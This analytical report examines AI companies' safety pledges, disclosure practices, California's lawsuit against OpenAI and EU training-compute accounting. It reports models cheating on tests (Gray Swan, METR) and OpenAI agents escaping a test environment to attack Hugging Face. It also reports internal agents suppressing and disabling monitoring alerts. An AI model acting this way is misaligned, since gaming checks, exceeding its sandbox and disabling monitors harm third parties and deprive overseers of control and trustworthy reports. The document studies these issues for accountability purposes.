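The Future of Life Institute's index updates part of this record to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, still had no published framework sixteen months after the deadline, and the institute told Mistral to publish a full one. Z.ai received a D- for its framework and Mistral an F. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, received the same two grades. The match is partly automatic, since the experts had little to grade, but it means that signing alone made no visible difference.

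Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies the institute had also graded in its previous edition, four did worse and one, Meta, did better. Small changes in grade may not mean much because the institute had added two indicators and a reviewer. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

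The index is best read as an informed opinion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several members of the panel share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. The index also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess frameworks, so it isn't independent confirmation of SaferAI's own study. The institute acknowledged that it had to assume companies' official reports were truthful, which is a serious limitation in a study of whether companies can be trusted.

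Companies have been less consistent about publishing system cards. Stelling and colleagues reported that xAI released its Grok 4 model in 2025 without one, despite its commitment to share evaluation results. In October 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Argon with what Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #190*, called "a robust safety report". OpenAI also published a system card for its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. These publications are weak evidence of whether companies keep voluntary promises, because California law now requires such reports.

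Tracking delays also depends on a few volunteers and nonprofits. When the Future of Life Institute compiled its July index, two of the trackers it relied on or recommended, both run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, had not been updated since September 2025. Someone who checks a year later may not notice that a system card came out a month after its model.

Testing the models themselves avoids some of these problems. In late 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 tests of how models behave, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without properly completing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the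 material it was processing, so a single grade for a whole company can hide large differences in how its models behave.

Gray Swan's results can contradict a claim about how a public model behaves, but they can't show whether a company appointed a risk officer or protected its model weights. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings.

### Did the pledges change anything?

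The best argument that the pledges worked is that they made safety frameworks normal and helped make them a legal requirement. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time of SaferAI's assessment. California now fines large developers that break their own frameworks, and the EU's code of practice requires its signatories to submit a framework. Legislators could point to existing frameworks as proof that companies could write them, which must have made the requirement harder to oppose.

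It's hard to know how much credit the pledges deserve for this. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and legislators might have required them anyway. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the White House commitments had changed companies' behaviour. Nearly every leading American AI developer had signed, so there is no good comparison group.

Critics could reply that companies kept the promises that were easy to keep and easy to see. Some evidence supports this. All sixteen White House signatories described their models' capabilities, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Pausing development would probably set a leading developer back more than anything else it has promised, and four of them have weakened that promise.

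But cost and visibility don't explain the whole pattern. Paying outsiders to find flaws is fairly cheap and easy to publicise, yet eight of the sixteen companies earned no points for it. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audits, though a company worth billions could easily afford them.

Companies seem to have kept their promises most reliably when they had a commercial reason to. Customers want to know what a model can do, and a list of forbidden uses, which every signatory except Apple published, may help a company deny responsibility for misuse. The scores may overstate what the pledges achieved, because companies might have published these things anyway, or understate it, because companies may have done useful work that they never disclosed. There is too little evidence to say which error is larger.

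The pledges led companies to write safety frameworks more reliably than to make firm commitments. Those frameworks are more valuable now that a regulator can enforce them. But a law that makes a company follow its own framework doesn't make a vague framework precise, so a developer with one of the weaker frameworks has made few promises that a court could find it had broken.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, tailored to each company and publicly verifiable, for instance through a report after six months. The White House Accord of 2026 has deadlines, but researchers who try to score it in a few years will face the same uncertainty unless its signatories choose to publish their audit results.

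## How can a safety declaration be defensible on paper and still mislead?

Researchers who score companies on their published promises can spot a missing document or a vague clause. They have more trouble spotting a declaration that is specific, on time and arguably true but misleads most readers. A company can produce one by writing a condition with two plausible readings, changing a promise before it becomes hard to keep, publishing only its best results, or choosing a favourable way to score them. There can be innocent reasons for each of these, so judging them depends largely on what the company knew and disclosed.

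### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, classifies models by how dangerous their capabilities are in several areas. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that this was the first model OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, a label reserved for a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Such a model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

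OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had High capability in cybersecurity. The model was the first to meet the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests, but OpenAI considered this necessary, not sufficient, for High capability. Because the company couldn't rule it out, it applied "the associated safeguards" as a precaution.

The dispute is about which safeguards OpenAI's framework required. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that they included safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these in place before the release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that, if the group is right, OpenAI broke its own framework, which SB 53 had made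 legally binding the month before.

OpenAI replied that it needs these extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

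The definition of High capability favours the Midas Project's reading. It contains no condition about how long a model can work alone, and the system card presents the safeguards as a consequence of the High classification. Someone who read only that would expect all the safeguards for High cyber capability to apply. OpenAI relies on the phrase "in conjunction with", which comes from the system card, a document the company published when it was already releasing the model.

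OpenAI's reading is easier to defend as a policy than as an interpretation of its framework. Misuse safeguards deal with criminals who ask a model for help, while misalignment safeguards deal with a model that does something nobody asked for. A model that loses track of its task after an hour can do less damage on its own than one that can keep working for a week, so a developer could sensibly reserve misalignment safeguards for models that are both skilled at hacking and able to work alone for long periods. But OpenAI could have written this into the framework, which SB 53 lets companies change.

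Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this. It relied on the opinion of internal experts and on tests it considered reasonable proxies. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the system card, OpenAI also credits GPT-5.3-Codex with "proficiency in autonomous operations" and with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". These phrases don't help OpenAI's case, although they describe cybersecurity tests, and long-range autonomy may mean something more demanding.

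OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties inconsistently. It applied safeguards for cyber capability because it couldn't rule out the danger, but omitted them for autonomy because its tests hadn't demonstrated the danger. Under the more cautious rule, it would have had to rule out long-range autonomy before omitting those safeguards, which would have been difficult without a definitive test. This inconsistency seems to be the strongest criticism of the decision, and it holds even if OpenAI is right about the disputed wording.

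In court, the ambiguity would probably help OpenAI more against a charge that it falsely claimed to have complied than against a charge that it broke its framework. SB 53's good-faith exemption could protect the claim, but to rule on the second charge, a court would have to decide what the framework required. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

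In OpenAI's favour, the system card disclosed the interpretation, so critics could challenge it within days. But someone who saw only the announcement that OpenAI was treating the model as High would have been more reassured than someone who read the whole document. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by listing every safeguard for each classification, the conditions attached to each safeguard, and the test for whether each condition applies.

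### Anthropic's promise to pause

A clearly worded promise doesn't help much if the company can rewrite it before having to act on it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models, or delaying their release, whenever its safety measures had fallen behind the models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

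The new policy introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out Anthropic's safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess its models' dangers and the measures against them. Outsiders may learn more from these documents than they did from the old policy. But a company can publish an alarming risk report and carry on, whereas the old pledge would have required Anthropic to stop.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers may set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't really have helped anyone by stopping model training. Anthropic had also hoped that governments and rivals would adopt similar rules, but they had done so more slowly than it expected. The argument is coherent, because in the earlier example of two developers who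 both promise a 30-day test, keeping the promise puts a developer at a much greater disadvantage if its rival breaks it.

Critics can reply that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause is most valuable when a developer has a lot to lose by pausing, usually because of competition. If Anthropic would pause only with a significant lead, the promise applies mainly when Anthropic has the least to lose, and Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the policy, told TIME that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

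The earlier pledge wasn't absolute either. From October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. A careful reader could therefore have predicted that Anthropic wouldn't always stop alone, but most people who had heard of the pledge probably hadn't read that provision.

Anthropic announced the change, and nobody has shown that the company didn't mean the pledge when it made it. By the distinctions drawn at the start, this is a changed promise, not a lie. It still matters to people who relied on the promise, such as an employee who chose Anthropic over a competitor because of it, or a legislator who thought voluntary policies made a law less urgent. The policy also kept its name, so the sentence "Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy" was true in 2024 and is still true, but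 it no longer implies the same commitment. Anyone who cites such a policy should give the version and date.

The Future of Life Institute found a similar retreat at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies may have retreated because each doubted its rivals, but a political climate less favourable to regulation could also explain it. A notice period would make such promises more reliable. If a weaker policy applied only to models whose training began at least a year after the policy was announced, a company couldn't relax the rules for a model it had nearly finished.

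### Publishing the best of many results

A company can't withdraw a system card in the same way, but it can choose which results to put in it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues documented a version of this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turned the votes into a ranking that developers often cited when they launched a model.

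Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased variants on the site and could publish only the score they preferred. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 that month.

Suppose 27 variants are equally good and measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high by luck. The company can truthfully publish that score, because the variant did achieve it. Readers would need to know about the other 26 to see that it's inflated.

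In practice, variants differ in quality, so picking the best one is partly ordinary product development. The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed some of the paper's claims and defended private testing, arguing that it helps developers learn what people prefer and that all developers could take part. This defence is reasonable as long as the public receives the model that earned the score, which didn't happen with Llama 4. Meta publicised the score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second, but the version people could download ranked far lower when the site added it.

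Meta had labelled the tested version as experimental, and it denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and they updated their rules. The episode is now mainly of historical interest because Meta has moved on from Llama 4, but the same temptation exists wherever a developer can run a test many times and decide afterwards what to publish.

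Partial reporting can also mislead in safety tests, where the flattering result may be the one that makes a model look harmless. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex contains two examples. In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges, citing technical problems, and the model scored 90%. With all 40, the score would have been between about 77% and 92%, depending on the missing six. The omission did little harm because OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, and readers can work out the range from the numbers it disclosed. The card also shows only "a subset" of OpenAI's tests for forbidden content, and readers can't calculate a similar range there without knowing what the remaining tests found.

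This doesn't suggest that OpenAI hid bad results. A complete list of tests, even without details of each, would let readers see how much they were missing. Medical researchers address the same problem by registering trials before running them, so that others can notice if the results never appear. AI developers could likewise register their tests in advance with an outside evaluator, who could keep the list confidential until release.

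### Counting attempts, refusals and cheating

Even when a developer publishes every result, the score can depend on how the results are counted. METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated.

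A model's measured ability can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. It solves 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rate is below the 50% used to define the time horizon. The estimated horizon can change much more than the success rate, because the evaluator has to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed only half the time. If the model rarely fails even the longest tasks, that length is far outside the range tested. METR did not consider its June figures robust.

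A developer could cite any of METR's three figures without lying, although the highest is almost 24 times the lowest. It could use the highest to impress customers or the lowest to reassure a regulator. If a safety framework required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, the choice of figure alone would determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them. Any framework that relies on a measure of autonomy has this problem, including OpenAI's framework as OpenAI interprets it.

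No way of counting cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure may understate what a model could do if it tried to solve the task properly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. How often a model cheats is also important safety information, and an evaluator who reports only one time horizon leaves it out.

The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex gives another example of how scoring affects the result. For one set of hacking challenges, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in twelve attempts. For another set, it measured how often a single attempt succeeded. A model that solves each challenge one time in five would score about 93% on average by the first method and 20% by the second. OpenAI had reasons for using both, since the first shows the most a model can do and the second shows how consistently it does it. A developer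 that wanted its model to look harmless could use the second method throughout.

Models also sometimes refuse to answer dangerous questions. On one biology test, GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 8.3% of the time, and the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 30% of the time. If refusals count as wrong answers, the score understates what a model could reveal if somebody found a way to make it answer. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which is less convenient for the company because it makes its models look more dangerous.

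Whenever reasonable people might score a test differently, developers could publish the least favourable reasonable result next to their preferred one. Readers could then judge how much the preferred scoring method had improved the result.

### California's case against OpenAI

A case brought by California may show when courts will agree with critics that a safety declaration is misleading. It concerns the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment. About 700 agents allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its company, OpenAI Group PBC.

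Bonta argues that OpenAI had given the public a false picture of how it tests its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts several of the company's assurances with what the state alleges was really happening:

| What OpenAI allegedly assured the public | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
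| Its test environments were strong enough to keep models from breaking out and doing damage | It used a flawed environment for models that it knew to be dangerous, and it has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring | It removed protections during experiments that it uses in its public models, and it broke its own internal policies |

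Some of these assurances are harder to disprove than others. People can argue indefinitely about whether monitoring was "robust", and courts often treat such words as ordinary promotion. "Constant oversight" is more specific but still ambiguous. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A company could call an automatic monitor that runs all day "constant oversight", while readers might imagine people watching. Nobody has established that OpenAI would use this defence, but a court would need to know the company's exact words and what an ordinary reader would have taken them to mean.

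The phrase "ignored or missed" also covers two situations. If employees saw that agents were escaping and OpenAI continued to promise strict control, the promise was misleading by then. If nobody noticed, OpenAI may have believed what it said, and the case looks more like carelessness. Internal messages from those weeks could help show which happened.

### The laws California chose

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint's title page cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code for the first claim and section 3494 of the Civil Code for the second.

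Neither of the two claims is brought under SB 53, but the law could still play a part, since a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's ban on false statements covers only a developer's compliance with its published framework and catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but nobody has suggested that it did that much harm, so the state would have to argue that OpenAI's statements concerned a risk of harm on that scale. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, but these may not be the same as its published framework.

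The Unfair Competition Law is better suited to claims about misleading statements, because it doesn't require a statement to be false. In a 2002 case about Nike's public defense of working conditions in its suppliers' factories, California's Supreme Court explained that the state's consumer laws also cover statements that are true but likely to deceive the public. The court allowed the case to go ahead, but the parties settled the following year, so no court decided whether Nike had misled anyone. Nike's statements, like OpenAI's assurances, were about conditions that the company's customers couldn't inspect.

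The public nuisance claim is different because it concerns conduct. OpenAI could lose it even if all its statements had been accurate, on the grounds that its testing endangered other people's computers. If the state won only this claim, the ruling would not show that OpenAI had deceived anyone.

The state asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. But a misleading statement that reaches many people can count as many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The maximum per violation is therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI might have to pay.

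Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. In the earlier calculation, a firm kept its gain even when it was caught. Taking the gain away helps, but doesn't deter a firm by itself unless the firm is sure to be caught. With a gain of $300 million and a one in five chance of losing it, the firm still comes out $240 million ahead on average. The proposed court orders could matter more, because they might change how OpenAI tests future models.

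### OpenAI's reply and the dispute over disclosure

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what had happened, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that don't follow the company's instructions or goals.

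These steps all came after the attack. They may influence what a judge orders OpenAI to do next, but they don't answer the allegation that its earlier assurances were misleading. The fact that other developers have the same problem doesn't help OpenAI much either, unless it had told the public about the problem. IBTimes UK noted that no court has ruled on either claim.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been since July. California Attorney General Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in the autumn. It alleges that it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri told CBS News that the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Both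 accounts could be partly true, since a company can publish long reports about one incident and withhold details of others.

The state's own figures can also mislead. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta used that figure when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. IBTimes UK pointed out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but outsiders can't tell how many without the details that Bonta says OpenAI withheld.

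Part of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cited both. Other developers may conclude that candour is risky and publish less, which is why Kolt and colleagues wanted to protect companies from liability for honest reporting. But that protection shouldn't cover earlier assurances that the report shows were wrong. Otherwise a company could mislead the public and escape the consequences by later admitting the truth.

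### Other investigations

A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded information from OpenAI about the breach and believes the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged effects on children and other users, but those cases concern a public product, not OpenAI's statements about testing.

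An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The agency may find nothing to pursue. Its long-standing test for deception covers omissions as well as statements, if they are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. That could include selective reporting, where every number a company publishes is correct but its omissions mislead. But the FTC would have to show that the omission mattered to customers, which would be easier for a claim about a coding assistant's reliability than for one about an experimental model that no customer had used.

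## How can training compute be under-reported, and who could tell?

Developers estimate training compute rather than measure it directly, and two reasonable estimates for the same model can fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold. That makes false declarations harder to expose, although a number ought to be easier to check than whether OpenAI's oversight was "constant", which lawyers could dispute for years.

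### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published a study of these estimates by four outside researchers, whose views are not necessarily the Commission's. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give two formulas. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

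A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could perform each second if it never had to wait, but it spends a lot of time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average, usually between 20% and 60% when training language models. Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. The H100's peak speed is 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

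The other formula starts from the model:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to improve the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only these active parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, counting them all would make the estimate ten times too high.

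Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and all 405 billion of its parameters are active. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. A more detailed calculation that accounts for some very long training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25.

Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, or about 90 days at 30%. Both durations fit the two to four months that large training runs usually take. The two formulas are therefore consistent, but someone who knew only the number of chips couldn't tell which utilisation was right.

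### A training run on both sides of the threshold

For Llama this uncertainty makes no legal difference, because the model is far above the EU threshold either way. It matters for smaller runs. Suppose a developer trains a model on 4,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation:

4,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.4 = 1.24 × 10^25

This is above the 10^25 threshold, so the developer has to notify the Commission. If it declares a utilisation of 30% instead, the formula gives 9.3 × 10^24, and the model appears to be below the threshold. Even if the developer reports the number of chips, their speed and the dates truthfully, the result depends on whether it declares a utilisation above or below about 32%.

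A regulator with only the paperwork would struggle to refute the lower figure, since both utilisations are normal. The parameter formula would help little, because honest estimates by the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, according to Erben and colleagues. If the model had 100 billion active parameters and 20.7 trillion training tokens, the formula would give 1.24 × 10^25, which is a third more than the declared figure and within that range. Erben and colleagues give a gap of more than a factor of ten as an example of one that would be implausible and count as evidence of non-compliance.

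Agreement between the two estimates wouldn't prove much either. Developers often calculate utilisation from the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes per second. Both estimates then use the same information, so they agree even if the developer has understated the number of tokens.

A developer could also cross the threshold by mistake, because it may have to estimate compute before training ends. A developer that planned on 31% utilisation would expect 9.6 × 10^24 operations, but the total would be 1.03 × 10^25 if the chips achieved 33%. The European Commission (2025) accepts any estimation method if the developer's best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. In the main example, the true figure is 33% higher than the declared one, just outside this margin. A slightly smaller gap would be within it, but a developer that knew its chips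 had achieved 40% couldn't honestly give 31% as its best judgement.

Outsiders would struggle to prove what the developer knew. Its engineers would almost certainly know the real utilisation, because major developers carefully track how they use such expensive compute. The engineers' logs would be much better evidence than a figure prepared for the regulator.

Erben and colleagues suggested requiring developers to report both estimates and using the harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the lower figure. In the example, this would give 1.07 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, if the developer reported its parameters and tokens truthfully. The Commission instead lets developers choose one method, though it expects them to document their assumptions.

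### What counts as training?

Even a developer with perfect records has to decide which operations to include. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training but doesn't list everything that belongs in it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, announced in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), set a general rule that developers should count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for guidelines on the same subject, so there may be a newer version to check before relying on the details.

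The guidelines are not legally binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. A developer that counts compute differently from the guidelines may therefore be wrong without having lied.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, proposed a broader count. They expected that if the rules left out certain activities, developers would have a reason to move more of their work into those activities. The three approaches differ most in these areas:

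| Compute used for | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model that then teaches a smaller one (distillation) | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Further training by the same developer (fine-tuning) | Included | Included | Included, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Training an existing model that becomes the starting point for a larger one (model expansion) | Included | By default, only the largest component | Included, unless someone else released the model for free |
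| Generating training data with a model (synthetic data) and keeping it private | Included, even for data the developer discards | Excluded if the data is reusable | Included |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded if someone else released it for free |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Excluded | Excluded | Included if they were part of developing the model |

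Distillation may be the most important gap. If a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model and 5 × 10^24 to train a small one on the large one's answers, the small model is below the threshold even if it acquires many of the large one's abilities. The Commission could still designate it on other grounds.

Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported spending less than $6 million to train its V3 model. V3 had learned partly from R1, a more powerful DeepSeek model, and the company had not reported what R1 cost to develop. The $6 million figure may have been accurate for the work it covered, but many readers took it as the cost of building such a model.

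The rule on synthetic data can also change the total greatly. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six. If a developer keeps only one in ten of the tokens it generates, it uses 20 operations per parameter for each one it keeps. Including this work would more than quadruple the count for that part of the training, if the generating model and the trained model are the same size and the developer trains on each kept token once. The Commission leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data.

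According to law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), fine-tuning by the original developer is part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so a company could use more compute to modify Llama than the EU's 10^25 systemic-risk threshold for a model built from scratch and still not become a provider. According to law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, if the company can't find out how much compute the original took, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models.

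Developers can also divide a run among several cloud companies or work on a model together. The Commission's annex on counting compute has no specific rule for this, but its general rule refers to the model's total compute, so it shouldn't matter who owned the chips. It may still be unclear who must add up the figures. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as a single developer. If one company trains a model and another improves it, Erben and colleagues recommend notifying the Commission once it is reasonably certain that the combined total will exceed the threshold.

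### Seven accounting principles

Casper and colleagues would base any compute or cost threshold on seven principles:

1. Count everything the developer spends on a project, including abandoned versions and models that only helped to build the final one.
2. Leave out open models and data that the developer obtained for free from others.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates when exact figures aren't practical.
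5. Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for compute and for cost.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The first principle closes many gaps, but a developer's research often benefits several models, so somebody has to decide how much of it to attribute to each. Casper and colleagues accept that such grey areas are inevitable. They also suggest an exception to the second principle for open models that the same developer released shortly before the project began.

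The third principle is meant to avoid discouraging safety work. But Erben and colleagues warn against exempting safety training, because it can also make a model more capable and the two effects are hard to separate. The Commission excludes tests such as red-teaming but includes any training that directly changes the model's parameters, even if the developer is only teaching it to refuse criminal requests.

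Separate thresholds for cost and compute would help because some projects look small on only one measure. For example, paying people to write data is expensive but uses no compute, while generating it by machine uses a lot of compute but little money.

Itemised reports may be the most useful of these ideas because they don't require everyone to agree first on what counts as training compute. If a developer listed the compute for its main training run, synthetic data, fine-tuning and experiments separately, a regulator could add up the items it thought the law covered. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, published a guide in 2024 that recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out abandoned versions. Casper and colleagues objected that this would let developers omit substantial parts of their work. But a developer that reports only a single total can hide such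 choices under any definition.

### Comparing estimates

The easiest check is whether a developer's figures are consistent. A regulator can compare the hardware estimate with the parameter estimate, or estimate compute from how well the model performs. Researchers have found that language models' prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute grows, so a model that performs much better than its declared compute would suggest deserves a closer look. This method requires no confidential information. But developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same compute, and a distilled model may perform like a much larger one, so good performance doesn't prove that a declaration is false.

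Regulators can make these comparisons now. The AI Act requires developers to keep records of a model's design, compute, training time and energy use, and to hand them over on request. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. The requests didn't in themselves mean that any company had broken the law.

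Comparing estimates can expose careless mistakes and wildly false figures, but not a set of false figures that agree with one another. It also depends on people with the time and expertise to do it. The EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Electricity records

An electricity supplier measures consumption for its own purposes, so its records are harder to dispute than the developer's estimate. Suppose each of the 4,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. Over 90 days they would use about 12 million kilowatt-hours. If the developer claimed to have used only 2,000 chips, the electricity bill would show about twice the expected consumption.

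But the developer in the example reported its chips truthfully and understated only their utilisation. Chips use electricity while they wait for data, so the bill might be almost the same at 30% utilisation as at 40%. The bill also wouldn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. Electricity records are therefore better evidence of how many chips ran, and for how long, than of how much training they did.

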